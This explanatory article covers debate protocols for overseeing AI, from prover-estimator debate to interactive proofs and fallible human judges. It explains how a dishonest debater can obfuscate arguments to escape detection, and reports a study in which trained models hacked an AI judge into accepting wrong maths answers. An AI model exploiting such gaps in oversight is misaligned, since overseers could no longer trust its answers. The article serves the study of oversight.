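Suppose ρ = 4, d = 3, and Bob says that a true claim is certainly false. He can divide his error by four in each round without contradicting himself, and in the table he does so in every round.

| Stage | Stake | Bob's probability for the claim | His probability for each new subclaim | Alice's average gain |
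|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/256 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Round 1 | 1/64 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Round 2 | 1/16 | 3/4 | 15/16 | 0 |
| Round 3 | 1/4 | 15/16 | 63/64 | 0 |
| Human verdict | 1 | 63/64 | – | 1/64 |

When the person says that the last claim is true, Bob is off by only 1/64, but the stake has grown to 1, so he loses 1/64. If he had started telling the truth in round 2, he would have been off by 1/4 with a stake of 1/16 and lost the same amount, so he can't reduce his loss by choosing when to stop lying. If he had told the truth from the start, he would have lost only the opening 1/256.

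An honest Alice can therefore count on 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>, which is 1/256 here. She only has to give true answers, say in which direction Bob is wrong, and always pick the subclaim where he is furthest off.

### What the theorem guarantees

The July 2026 revision of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves two results about questions drawn from a fixed distribution, such as a training set.

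- **Completeness.** Suppose an honest prover can answer every subclaim correctly on all but a fraction γ of questions, and its splits are ρ-stable on all but a fraction γ. Then on at least 1 − 2γ of the questions its average payoff is at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>, however powerful or dishonest the estimator is.
- **Soundness.** For any prover and any η above zero, there is an estimator of limited size that holds the prover's average payoff below c/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> + η, where c is the fraction of questions that the prover answers correctly.

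With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest prover that can handle every question gets at least 1/256. A prover that lies on a tenth of the questions gets less than 0.9/256 + η. The honest prover therefore does better only if η is smaller than 0.1/256, or 1/2,560.

Another theorem describes the equilibrium in which Alice commits to her strategy first and Bob responds. If γ is 1%, and η and the players' room for improvement are both small enough, Alice answers fewer than 5% of questions incorrectly.

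Soundness holds even if the splits are unstable or the subclaims can't be answered. Alice won't gain on average by lying, however obscure she makes her argument. If no stable argument exists, completeness suffers, because an honest Alice may have no way to win with the truth. The authors therefore call stability a requirement for usefulness, not for safety.

The guarantee holds on average over questions. Bob's odds may be badly wrong on some questions, and Alice may profit from lying on them, as long as she doesn't profit overall. This can be good enough for training, where the aim is to make honesty the better policy, but it doesn't guarantee that any single answer is correct. A protocol from October 2026 removes this limitation for the same class of problems.

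### The error in the 2025 version

The main theorem in the 2025 preprint had an error in its definition of stability. The definition used Bob's *conditional* probability for each subclaim, given the answers to the ones before it. If all of these probabilities were within ε of the truth, whatever the earlier answers were, his error on the main claim had to be *smaller* than ε. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's example, if Bob thinks each subclaim is 90% likely, he should think the main claim is, say, 95% likely.

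This leaves out a Bob whose errors all occur together. Suppose he says there is a 99% chance that all 99 studies are sound and a 1% chance that they are all worthless. His overall probability for each study is off by only 1%, and so is his probability for the main claim. But once the first study turns out to be worthless, his probability for the second drops to zero, so the old definition doesn't cover him.

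The revision fixed the definition by using Bob's overall probability for each subclaim and allowing his errors to depend on one another in any way. The old definition required ρ to be less than 1. Under the new one, ρ is at least 1 for any split that matters, because Bob's errors can always occur together. The revised theorem allows errors to grow from level to level and raises the stakes to match.

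The correction requires Bob to state a probability for every combination of answers, and it raises the bound on his work from a multiple of 2<sup>2q</sup> to a multiple of 2<sup>3q</sup>.

### What it costs to be Bob

Bob may be unable to answer the subclaims, but he has to set odds on them that Alice can't beat. The proof builds his strategy by having Alice play against it.

1. Give every combination of answers the same probability.
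2. Look for a bet, put together from Alice's own choices, that would beat these odds by more than a small amount δ on average.
3. If there is one, shift the odds slightly against it and look again.
4. If there isn't, stop.

Methods from the theory of machine learning show that this ends after at most on the order of 2<sup>q</sup>/δ<sup>2</sup> shifts. The resulting strategy needs at most on the order of

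q · 2<sup>3q</sup> · n · d<sup>2</sup> / η<sup>2</sup>

steps, each of which may call Alice, where n is the length of the question. The q subclaims have 2<sup>q</sup> combinations of answers. That number comes in three times: in the number of shifts, in the work for each shift, and in writing out all the probabilities at the end. The d<sup>2</sup>/η<sup>2</sup> appears because Bob has to keep Alice's total gain from all the rounds below η, so δ has to be smaller when there are more rounds.

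The exponential factor means that q has to stay small. The value of 2<sup>3q</sup> is 512 for q = 3, about a billion for q = 10, and about 10<sup>89</sup> for the 99 studies. The majority of 99 studies illustrates stability well, but nobody could run the proof's version of Bob on it.

The small payoffs also increase the computation needed. If q = 10, ρ = 4, d = 3 and η is 1% of the honest prover's 1/256, the formula without its unknown constant gives about 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> steps for each bit of the question. The complete argument has only 1,000 claims at the bottom, so Bob would be far better off checking them all.

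The protocol is meant for much deeper arguments, but even there the bound isn't always an improvement. Each extra level multiplies the size of the full argument by q. It also divides the honest payoff by ρ, so η has to shrink by the same factor, and Bob's bound grows by about ρ<sup>2</sup>. The bound therefore grows more slowly than the full argument only if q is larger than ρ<sup>2</sup>. With ρ = 4, that requires at least 17 subclaims, which makes 2<sup>3q</sup> about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup>. These numbers are much smaller when the evidence is nearly unanimous. If five studies all agree and the majority decides, ρ is 5/3 and 2<sup>3q</sup> is about 33,000.

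These are upper limits on what Bob needs, and a trained model might manage with much less. However, nobody can run the procedure in the proof, because checking whether a bet beats the odds requires the true answers, which may take exponential time to find. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, and he would still have to be found through training.

### Bob has to know what Alice knows

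One commenter on the 2025 post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the paper assumes the two have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. If Bob can see Alice's reasoning or context and the two are similar, he thinks Alice shouldn't be able to hide anything. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, he expects she could make arguments Bob can't defend against. The theorem formalizes the assumption of shared heuristics by letting Bob call Alice as often as his budget permits.

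Doubly-efficient debate protects an honest debater from a liar with unlimited power, but only for arguments short enough to write out in full. Prover-estimator debate can in principle handle longer arguments, but only if the gap in power between the debaters is small.

### True arguments that the protocol rejects

A mathematical proof usually fails if any one step fails, so a proof with 100 steps has a ρ of 100. If the developers set the stakes for ρ = 4, Bob can dilute a lie about such a proof much faster than the stakes grow. With three levels that each split into 100 necessary subclaims, his error is one in a million by the time the human decides. Alice's payoff for a perfectly correct argument drops from 1/256 to about a millionth.

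The theorem would still hold if the developers set the stakes for ρ = 100 instead. But the honest payoff would then be 1/100<sup>4</sup>, and they would gain nothing over a much simpler scheme in which Bob challenges subclaims at random. In that scheme, Bob catches a single hidden error about once in q<sup>d</sup> debates, far too rarely to train on. With stable arguments, about ρ<sup>d</sup> debates are enough.

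The protocol can't easily make an exception for honest proofs, because Bob can give the same answer to a correct proof as to an obfuscated one: that one step in 100 is wrong and he doesn't know which. When the proof is correct, Bob is off by only a hundredth of a stake, so that is all the honest prover can win.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests treating the two kinds of claim separately. Alice could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, where a program checks every step, and the debate could handle fuzzier claims that rest on noisy evidence. This would help with mathematics and perhaps parts of software. It wouldn't help with a long chain of informal reasoning in which every link matters, like many of the physics arguments in the OpenAI experiments.

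Alice can sometimes make an argument more stable by finding several independent pieces of evidence for each claim and letting the majority decide, an approach that goes back to John von Neumann's work on error correction. The 2025 preprint warned that safety then depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol doesn't check. If ten studies all used the same faulty dataset, they amount to one piece of evidence, and a majority of them means very little. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a human judge could tell if the evidence was independent.

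Chen and colleagues use a similar kind of robustness to do without the second debater. If the result of a computation stays the same when a small fraction ε of the human answers are wrong, a judge can check a single prover by testing on the order of 1/ε answers. They argue that this is a natural requirement, since people make mistakes and a result that depends on every one of their answers isn't very meaningful. That seems right for surveys and literature reviews, but it is less convincing for a proof, where each step may be easy to judge and the conclusion still needs all of them.

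### Did this solve obfuscated arguments?

Beth Barnes, who had described the problem in 2020, was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should be "a substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. She called the paper's title "a bit misleading". Irving agreed, and said that UK AISI hoped to see more experiments with human participants and more datasets designed to provoke obfuscation, because most experiments since the original ones had been too weak to detect it.

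Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the safety case sketch, asked Barnes why she wouldn't update more. He suggested that she might already have seen obfuscation as a threat only to completeness, or that a proof that a small Bob exists might be too weak to matter in practice. Barnes said she had always thought of obfuscation as a completeness problem, since a judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, including honest ones. She added that the new protocol doesn't solve the examples in the original post.

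She was responding to the 2025 definition of stability, which she called "pretty strong" and which didn't allow errors to grow at all from one level to the next. The revised definition is looser. A claim that depends on all three of its subclaims has a ρ of 3, which the protocol can handle if the debate isn't too deep. The protocol still can't handle long chains of necessary steps, so her main objection stands.

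Barnes still saw ways the problem might be manageable. Even if obfuscated arguments aren't hard to construct, debaters may usually be able to find a compact and stable argument for what they know. She thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her experiments had used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Alternatively, a better protocol might distinguish cases where the debaters could find a flaw if there were one. In a debate about a primality test, for instance, they can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma is right. Prover-estimator debate doesn't use this ability. It evaluates an argument by how its parts fit together, so it treats a proof that the debaters understand well the same way as one that nobody can check.

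## How large an argument can any debate protocol check?

Prover-estimator debate can reject an argument that both debaters understand perfectly well, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen) shows that there is limited room to improve on this. The paper gives a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments, and proves that no protocol can check them with much less work if the only way to find out how a person would judge something is to ask them.

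### Measuring how fragile an argument is

Both results use a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. Suppose Alice splits a claim into q subclaims, and an agreed rule combines their answers into an answer to the claim. The rule might require all the subclaims to be true (an AND, in computer science), or most of them. A *sensitive block* is a set of subclaims for which changing all the answers at once would change the answer to the main claim.

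When all the subclaims in an AND are true, each one is a sensitive block by itself. In the example where 66 of 99 studies support a claim and the majority decides, a sensitive block must include at least 17 of the 66.

One way to measure fragility is to count how many sensitive blocks fit side by side without overlapping. An AND of n subclaims has room for n. The 66 studies have room for three, because three blocks use up 51 studies and a fourth would bring the total to 68. The fractional version avoids this rounding by letting blocks overlap and count in part. It gives each sensitive block B a weight w<sub>B</sub> and takes the

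maximum of Σ<sub>B</sub> w<sub>B</sub>, where every w<sub>B</sub> ≥ 0 and, for each subclaim i, the blocks containing i have a total weight of at most 1.

This is a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the goal and the limits are all simple sums. For the studies, each unit of block weight uses at least 17 of the 66 available units, so the maximum is 66/17, or about 3.9. For an AND, the maximum is n.

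Fractional block sensitivity equals the stability ρ from prover-estimator debate. Suppose Bob's odds imply that, with probability ε times w<sub>B</sub>, exactly the subclaims in block B have the wrong answer. Because of the limit on the weights, each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. The main claim is wrong with probability ε times the sum of the weights. So the largest probability of error that errors of size ε in the subclaims can cause in the main claim is ε times the fractional block sensitivity. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* defines ρ as this multiplier of ε.

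We can also calculate ρ from the subclaims instead of the blocks. Each subclaim i gets a weight t<sub>i</sub>, chosen so that every sensitive block contains a total weight of at least 1 and the sum of all the weights is as small as possible. In the example, each supporting study gets 1/17 and the others get nothing, so the sum is again 66/17. Linear programming theory guarantees that the two calculations always agree. Bob uses the subclaim weights to decide where to look.

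### The protocol

Alice starts by answering the question. At each level, the debate then goes as follows.

1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims and says whether each one is true. If the agreed rule doesn't turn those answers into what she said about the current claim, she loses.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the split is. If the result is above ρ, a limit that the developers set in advance, Alice loses.
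3. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights t<sub>i</sub>, and it becomes the current claim.

After d levels a person answers the one remaining claim, and Alice wins if she gave the same answer.

If Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support her, Bob picks one of the 66 at random. If she says that only 50 do, ρ is 50, so Bob objects and wins without checking any studies.

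Bob only needs to understand how the argument fits together. He doesn't have to know which subclaims are false, or even estimate how likely they are to be true. In the PSPACE debate, by contrast, he had to find the false half himself.

The weights matter most when one subclaim is more important than the others. Suppose the claim about the studies also requires that the database listing them is genuine. That subclaim is a sensitive block by itself, so it gets a weight of 1, while each supporting study still gets 1/17. The weights add up to about 4.9, so Bob checks the database about a fifth of the time. If he picked evenly from the 67 subclaims, he would check it in one debate out of 67 on average.

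Calculating the weights could still take a lot of work for complicated rules. With q subclaims there may be up to 2<sup>q</sup> sensitive blocks, each putting a condition on the weights. Bob can work out the weights for a majority vote immediately, but in general he needs either a small q or a simple rule.

The protocol also assumes that each split is sound, meaning that the rule gives the right answer to the main claim whenever the subclaims have the right answers. Li and colleagues assume that a person can easily verify this. The rule may reject splits that are valid but hard to check. This matters because in some of the flawed physics arguments in the OpenAI experiments, the subclaims didn't support the claim above them.

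### Why repeated debates catch a lie

Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is false. Correct answers to all the subclaims would have led to the correct conclusion, so correcting the ones she got wrong would change her conclusion. This makes those subclaims a sensitive block, so their weights add up to at least 1. The weights of all the subclaims add up to at most ρ, because Bob would have objected otherwise. He therefore picks a subclaim that Alice got wrong with probability at least 1/ρ.

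The same argument applies at each later level, so after d levels the person sees a false answer with probability at least ρ<sup>−d</sup>.

This number may be small, so the developers run the debate many times and accept Alice's answer only if she wins every time. With about ρ<sup>d</sup> · log n runs, where n is the length of the question, the chance of missing a lie is tiny. An honest Alice with a stable argument wins every run if the judge never makes a mistake.

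Suppose q = 99 and d = 6. The full argument has 99<sup>6</sup>, or about 9.4 × 10<sup>11</sup>, claims at the bottom (leaves). If ρ is 4, a single run catches a lie with probability at least 1 in 4<sup>6</sup>, or 1 in 4,096, and about 19,000 runs catch it with 99% probability. At a minute per leaf, the person would need about two months of full-time work for the 19,000 runs and about 8 million years for the full argument. If the argument were an AND at every level, ρ would be 99 and ρ<sup>6</sup> would equal the total number of leaves.

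Alice also saves work, because she never has to write out the whole tree. In each run she answers 99 subclaims at each of six levels, or 594 in total, though she must be able to answer any subclaim that comes up.

The guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate. It holds for every question, while the earlier protocol's guarantee was an average over many questions. Bob can also use the same strategy against any Alice, whereas in prover-estimator debate his odds depend on how she plays. With enough runs, the honest side almost certainly wins whatever the other side does, and in this sense honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters. The incentive to be honest is much weaker in a single run. With ρ = 4 and d = 6, an honest Alice always wins, but a liar may also win 4,095 times out of 4,096.

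### Why no protocol can do much better

We can see why the required work can't be much lower by counting how many false leaves a lie needs. To overturn the claim about the studies, 17 of the 66 supporting subclaims have to be false. If each of those 17 depends on 66 subclaims of its own in the same way, 17 of its subclaims have to be false too, and so on. After six levels, there are 17<sup>6</sup>, or about 24 million, false leaves among 66<sup>6</sup>, or about 83 billion. That is about one in 3,400, or one in ρ<sup>6</sup> with ρ exactly 66/17. Someone who looks at only a few hundred leaves will probably miss all the false ones. With an AND at every level, there may be only one false leaf in the whole tree.

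Li and colleagues turn this into a theorem about any checker that consults a person at most m times. Suppose Alice's main claim is true. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, then there is some set of leaves whose answers, if changed, would overturn the claim, but the checker looks at at least one of them with probability at most m/ρ<sup>d</sup>. Suppose those answers are changed, so that the claim is false. Alice can defend it without any special skill by saying what she would have said if it were true, and the checker can't detect the difference unless it looks at one of the changed leaves.

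A checker that gives the right verdict with probability at least 1 − ε in both situations therefore needs

m ≥ (1 − 2ε) ρ<sup>d</sup>

answers. If ρ<sup>d</sup> is 4,096, being right 90% of the time takes at least 3,277 answers. The new protocol needs about 9,400 runs to catch 90% of lies, so it is within a factor of three of the minimum.

The checker in this theorem consists of the judge and an honest Bob working together. It sees the entire tree, can question Alice as much as it likes, and has unlimited computing power.

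The theorem counts Bob and the judge together, so it doesn't contradict earlier results in which the judge does very little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues found that the judge needs to read only a logarithmic number of bits, but their Bob is all-powerful and may consult the black box as often as he likes before he speaks. In doubly-efficient debate a person answers only one question, but Bob has to check all q<sup>d</sup> leaves to know which question to ask. Bob could also run the new protocol's random checks himself, predict what a person would say each time, and show the judge only a leaf where he expects Alice to lose. This would save the person's time if his predictions were accurate, but he would still have to make on the order of ρ<sup>d</sup> predictions.

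### What the lower bound assumes

The most important assumption is that human judgment is a black box. The checker can ask a person a question and get an answer, but cannot infer from it how the person would answer any other question.

The leaves must also be different questions. If all 99 subclaims of an AND reduced to the same question, one answer would settle them all.

The theorem also gives only the work needed to check a particular tree, and there might be a much better argument for the same conclusion. For example, Alice's tree of ranges for the claim that RSA-2048 is prime is an AND at every level, and nobody could test enough of its leaves to find the factor. But a primality test refutes the claim without looking at any of them. The test can do this because divisibility follows the rules of arithmetic and so isn't a black box.

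Li and colleagues suggest that a protocol might get past the limit by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. If Alice can answer every subclaim in her argument, so can Bob, and he can point directly to a false one. In an obfuscated argument, neither debater can answer every subclaim. A protocol that could tell these situations apart might accept long proofs that the debaters understand, which Barnes had also hoped for. Nobody has published such a protocol, and recognising when Alice knows the answers looks hard.

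### How the cost grows with the judge gap

We can rewrite the cost in terms of the size of the argument. Let N = q<sup>d</sup> be the number of leaves. Li and colleagues don't put it this way, but since ρ = q<sup>log ρ / log q</sup>, it follows that

ρ<sup>d</sup> = N<sup>log ρ / log q</sup>.

The exponent is 1 for an AND and smaller for more robust arguments. This table gives the exponent for arguments with six levels and 99 subclaims at each split.

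| What the claim needs | ρ | ρ<sup>6</sup> | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority, and all 99 support it | 2.0 | 60 | 0.15 |
| A majority, and 66 support it | 3.9 | 3,400 | 0.30 |
| A majority, and 60 support it | 5.5 | 26,000 | 0.37 |
| A majority, and 50 support it | 50 | 1.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 0.85 |
| All 99 | 99 | 9.4 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 1 |

A less capable judge may need a longer version of the same argument. In an earlier example, one judge needed 100,000 small steps and a less capable one needed a billion. If the extra length comes from adding levels of the same kind, checking the longer argument takes about 16 times as much work when the exponent is 0.30, and 10,000 times as much when every step is necessary.

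Robust arguments therefore greatly reduce the number of runs needed to handle a wide judge gap, but that number still grows without limit as the arguments get longer. With a million runs, the debate can have nine levels if ρ is 4, or 34 if ρ is 1.5. In the PSPACE theorem, by comparison, the number of rounds can grow with any fixed power of the question's length. A debate with 100 levels would take around 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> runs at ρ = 1.5, and around 10<sup>30</sup> for the simple halving argument, where ρ is 2.

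This counts heavily against the strong claim that people can rely on debate however far the debaters outstrip the judge. If arguments keep getting longer as the gap widens, no fixed budget is enough for every gap. But the arguments might not always get longer, because a more capable model may also find shorter explanations.

If developers reject arguments with more levels than they have enough runs to check, the guarantee still holds for the arguments they accept. The system would then have to leave some questions unanswered, including some it could answer correctly. Allowing deeper arguments without increasing the number of runs is dangerous. With 1,000 runs and an argument that needs a million, a dishonest debater could escape detection about 99.9% of the time.

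### Opening the black box

For some problems, a checker can do much better than the lower bound by using how the answers are calculated. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) includes examples that show the difference. In one, an organiser wants to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. Checking one of the schedule's J requirements at random may have only a 1/J chance of finding a single conflict, as in any AND.

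Suppose someone has multiplied two large grids of numbers, called matrices, and may have got one entry wrong. Checking one entry at random would again almost certainly miss the error. But a test by Rūsiņš Freivalds multiplies both the original matrices and the claimed product by a random list of zeros and ones, and compares the results. If any entry is wrong, the results differ at least half the time, so five tests, each with a new random list, all miss the error at most once in 32 times. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the usual way of multiplying takes about a billion multiplications, while each test takes a few million steps.

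In an interactive proof (IP), a polynomial-time verifier questions one untrusted prover, with no second debater. The verifier catches a lie with high probability, even if the prover has unlimited computing power. The theorem IP = PSPACE, which Adi Shamir published in 1992, shows that interactive proofs can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE.

The main idea is to turn logic into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The logical formula is now a polynomial, which also has a value when x is 5 or 12. The prover makes claims about polynomials that summarise an exponential number of cases. A single error would be hard to find among that many cases joined by "and", but two different polynomials of degree D in one variable agree on at most D points. So if the prover gives the wrong polynomial, it is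 wrong almost everywhere, and the verifier can expose it by trying one random number from a large range.

At the end, the verifier has to evaluate the polynomial version of the final check at the random numbers. This is easy if the check is a circuit, because each gate becomes a bit of arithmetic, but it isn't possible if the check is a person's opinion. For example, a person can say whether a research paper, which a computer stores as zeros and ones, has a clear methodological flaw. But the method would require their opinion of a string containing numbers like 5 and 12, which they couldn't give because the string doesn't represent any paper.

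Li and colleagues write that this method would require being able to "read the code" behind human judgment, which they consider implausible. They leave open whether relaxing the black-box assumption in some other way would help.

A model trained to predict human verdicts does have readable code, at least in the sense that its weights are available. An interactive proof could in principle show what such a model would output on an enormous number of questions. That would be useful if the model were reliable, but someone would still have to show that it correctly predicts people's verdicts on questions nobody has asked them.

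### Checking a single prover

Chen and colleagues study how much of this is possible when the computation queries a black box. They cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no interactive proof works for *all* such computations. The obstacle is again the AND, because the verifier has to check every answer from the black box if the result depends on all of them being right.

One way around this is to assume that the answers follow a simple formula. If the black box is a polynomial of low degree, a single query is enough, even if one wrong answer would ruin the computation. A standard technique turns any database into such a polynomial, but the verifier must then be able to query it at points that match no real entry. Chen and colleagues hope to extend this to black boxes that a simple machine-learning model could learn. It is unclear whether human judgment is anything like that.

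Their other approach is for robust computations, whose result still holds if a fraction ε of the answers are wrong. The simplest version of the check has four steps.

1. Alice carries out the whole computation and records every question for a person, along with its answer.
2. She sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of this record, which commits her to its contents.
3. She gives a short cryptographic proof that the computation produces her result if the recorded answers are right.
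4. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, Alice reveals them, and a person checks the answers.

If Alice's result is wrong, more than a fraction ε of her answers must be wrong, and the chance that every random check misses them is at most 14%. For ε = 1%, this takes 200 human answers, however long the computation is. The guarantee assumes that Alice can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give protocols that work against a prover with unlimited computing power, but these need more rounds and more work from the verifier.

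*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) also reduces the number of human answers to the order of 1/ε, using a written proof that the verifier reads in only a few places. The number of places grows like log N for a computation of size N.

This is consistent with the lower bound. A computation whose result stays the same when 1% of its answers are wrong has a sensitivity of at most about 100, whatever its size. In a deep tree of majority votes, the fraction of leaves a debater must falsify to change the result shrinks with every level, so ε shrinks too and the number of checks grows.

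Robustness in this sense is also more demanding than low sensitivity. In the database example, one wrong answer out of 100 can overturn the claim, so ε has to be below 1%. The method would then need more than 200 random checks for only 100 subclaims. Bob needs far fewer, because he knows to check the database more often than any single study.

The single prover also has to carry out the whole computation. In the six-level example that means recording 9.4 × 10<sup>11</sup> answers, whereas 19,000 runs of the new debate protocol take about 11 million. Everyone also has to agree on the computation in advance, while a debater can construct its argument during the debate. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem tasks that the verifier doesn't know how to describe, and many of the tasks people would want to give a superhuman system are probably of this kind.

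Random checks work only if Alice can't tell in advance where they will fall. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) proves this for written arguments that anyone can verify later with a fixed public procedure, without talking to the prover. If the procedure consults the black box far less often than the original computation did, it can't reliably reject false claims, even if the computation is robust and no matter how long the written argument is. The proof assumes the procedure uses no fresh randomness and any random string published in advance is much shorter than the question. Under those conditions, the errors can all be in answers the procedure never checks. A judge who checks only a small sample therefore has to choose it after Alice has committed to her answers.

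Chen and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, treat a person's answers as correct by definition. Zhang and colleagues allow the person to make mistakes while checking, and find that more checks aren't always better, because with each check the person might catch a false claim or wrongly reject a true one.

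## What happens when the judge makes mistakes or cannot follow?

Nearly all of these theorems treat the judge's answers as the truth, so perfect play can lead to a false conclusion when a real judge is wrong, as it did with the judge who believed that 15 is prime.

A judge's mistakes do more harm when a debater can predict them. Debaters can't exploit a random error, such as a tired judge pressing the wrong button. But if the judge makes a systematic error, such as mistaking long answers for careful ones, a debater can learn to write long answers.

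### Random errors

Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training, so they worry only about systematic ones. That seems broadly right, but random errors matter when a protocol rarely catches a lie.

With ρ = 4 and six levels, a single run of the protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* may have only a 1 in 4,096 chance of catching a lie, and developers accept Alice's answer only if she wins all of about 19,000 runs. The paper doesn't calculate how a fallible judge would affect this scheme, but we can do so from these numbers. If the judge wrongly rejects one true claim in 10,000, an honest Alice wins all 19,000 runs with probability 0.9999<sup>19,000</sup>, or about 15%.

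Developers could allow Alice a few losses, but they would have to know how many to allow. If the judge's errors make an honest Alice lose more than one run in 4,096, her record looks no better than a liar's would with a perfect judge. With the same fallible judge, a liar will lose only slightly more often than she does. If the judge errs 1% of the time, an honest Alice loses 1% of her runs and a liar may lose only 1.02%. Telling them apart with 99% confidence would take nearly four million runs. Developers would also have to know the judge's error rate to within about a hundredth of a percentage point, and that rate would have to be the same for honest and dishonest arguments.

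Few human judges are likely to be this reliable. In the 2020 physics debates, judges often needed at least 99% confidence in a final claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano called "probably unreasonable". Even a judge who was right 99% of the time would make about 41 mistakes in 4,096 runs.

The judge can be less accurate when the argument is more robust. If all 99 studies agree at every level, about one run in 60 catches a lie, so with the same 1% error rate an honest debater loses 1% of runs and a liar loses at least 2.6%. A deeper argument requires a more accurate judge because each run is less likely to catch a lie. With ρ = 4 and nine levels, only one run in 262,144 does.

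Having several judges vote on each final claim helps a great deal if their errors are independent. If 13 judges are each wrong one time in ten, the majority is wrong only about once in 10,000 votes, which is below the catch rate for six levels. Nine levels would take 21 judges. So if errors are random, people don't have to be very good judges, and the number of votes needed grows slowly as arguments get deeper.

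Independence is the difficult part. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for how the variance of a panel's error depends on the number of judges K, each judge's error rate ε and the average correlation c between their errors:

variance ∝ ε(1 − ε) · [1 + (K − 1)c] / K

Thirteen independent judges cut the variance to a thirteenth of a single judge's. If their errors have a correlation of one half, the variance falls only to about 54% of a single judge's, and if they all make the same mistakes, it doesn't fall at all. The best panel of three models in the study beat the best single model by 0.06 percentage points.

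### Errors a debater can steer towards

A small experiment in the 2018 debate paper shows how debaters can exploit a judge's weak spots. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and made conflicting claims about which digit it was. They took turns revealing pixels, six in all, to a neural network that acted as the judge. The judge's mistakes were spread fairly evenly over the digits when the pixels were chosen at random, but the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9 when the debaters chose them. The judge was particularly easy to convince that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9.

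Irving and colleagues suspected that their own rules caused this, because the debaters could reveal only bright pixels. An honest debater could not point to a dark spot where an 8 would have a line. Some systematic errors may therefore come from the protocol, and developers can fix those without finding better judges.

Models can learn to exploit such weaknesses during training without anyone pointing them out. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on school mathematics problems and rewarded them when a fixed AI judge accepted their solutions. One of the weaker judges went from accepting 68% of test answers to accepting 100%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 9%. Even the strongest judge in the main experiments accepted a solution that gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

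Wang's experiment had no opponent, and a second debater could have pointed to that sum. Debate should help with errors that the judge can recognise once someone points them out. It is harder to fix cases where the judge hears the correct objection and still sides with the liar.

Style alone can sway a judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read a debate between two AI systems about a detective story, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: padding its case, using jargon, including fallacies, or repeating an early piece of information to anchor the reader. On average, the tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not it was accusing the right person.

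Only 30% of participants could say which side had used a trick, and those who could were less likely than the others to pick that side (48% against 63%). Participants were also right more often when the side accusing the culprit spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). Developers can deal with this order effect by running each debate in both orders, but the tricks are harder to remove.

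These numbers show that people are susceptible to such tricks, but not that debaters would learn to exploit them. Liu and colleagues told the models which tricks to use, and kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one AI judge. They also let only one side use the trick. In self-play, both debaters could use the same tricks, so some of the effect might cancel out.

Majority voting doesn't correct errors that most judges share, and adding judges can make a wrong verdict more likely. If six people in ten hold the same false belief, a jury of 13 drawn at random gives the wrong verdict 77% of the time, and a jury of 101 about 98% of the time. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) saw something similar with panels of copies of one AI model in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. When they gave most of the copies the same false belief, majority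 voting preserved the error, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

### Judges who already believe the lie

In 2018, Irving and colleagues listed their own doubts about human judges. The first was belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion rather than by whether the conclusion follows. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may have no effective reply, because a debate follows only one line of argument and his may rest on a premise that the judge rejects, even though both debaters know it is true.

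Skilled debaters would also learn to reduce or amplify the judge's belief bias. Irving and colleagues think this would help if reducing the bias is easier than amplifying it, and hurt otherwise. Carro and colleagues' results are somewhat encouraging. Debate moved people away from false beliefs about science and technology, although more than four in ten still chose the wrong statement afterwards.

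The 2018 paper responds to belief bias by appealing to the threshold of judge performance above which only the debaters' capacity limits the result. If people fall below it, the paper suggests that developers could take a majority vote, give more weight to people who test well for open-mindedness, or train judges. They could also change the instructions, because people score higher on science tests when asked what they know instead of what they believe. It may also be enough to know which questions people judge badly and avoid those.

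A single threshold for judge accuracy works better for random errors than for systematic ones. If errors are independent, judges who are each right more than half the time can be good enough when enough of them vote. But adding votes doesn't remove a blind spot the judges share, and a longer argument may give a debater more chances to exploit it. People who judge today's arguments well enough could therefore fail on the longer ones that may be needed when debaters are further ahead of the judge.

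### Statements the judge doesn't understand

The judge may also not understand what the debaters are talking about. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The dispute might come down to four statements.

1. The "free" functor, which turns sets into groups, is a forgetful functor's left adjoint.
2. There is only one such forgetful functor.
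3. No functor has more than one left adjoint.
4. There is only one free functor of this kind.

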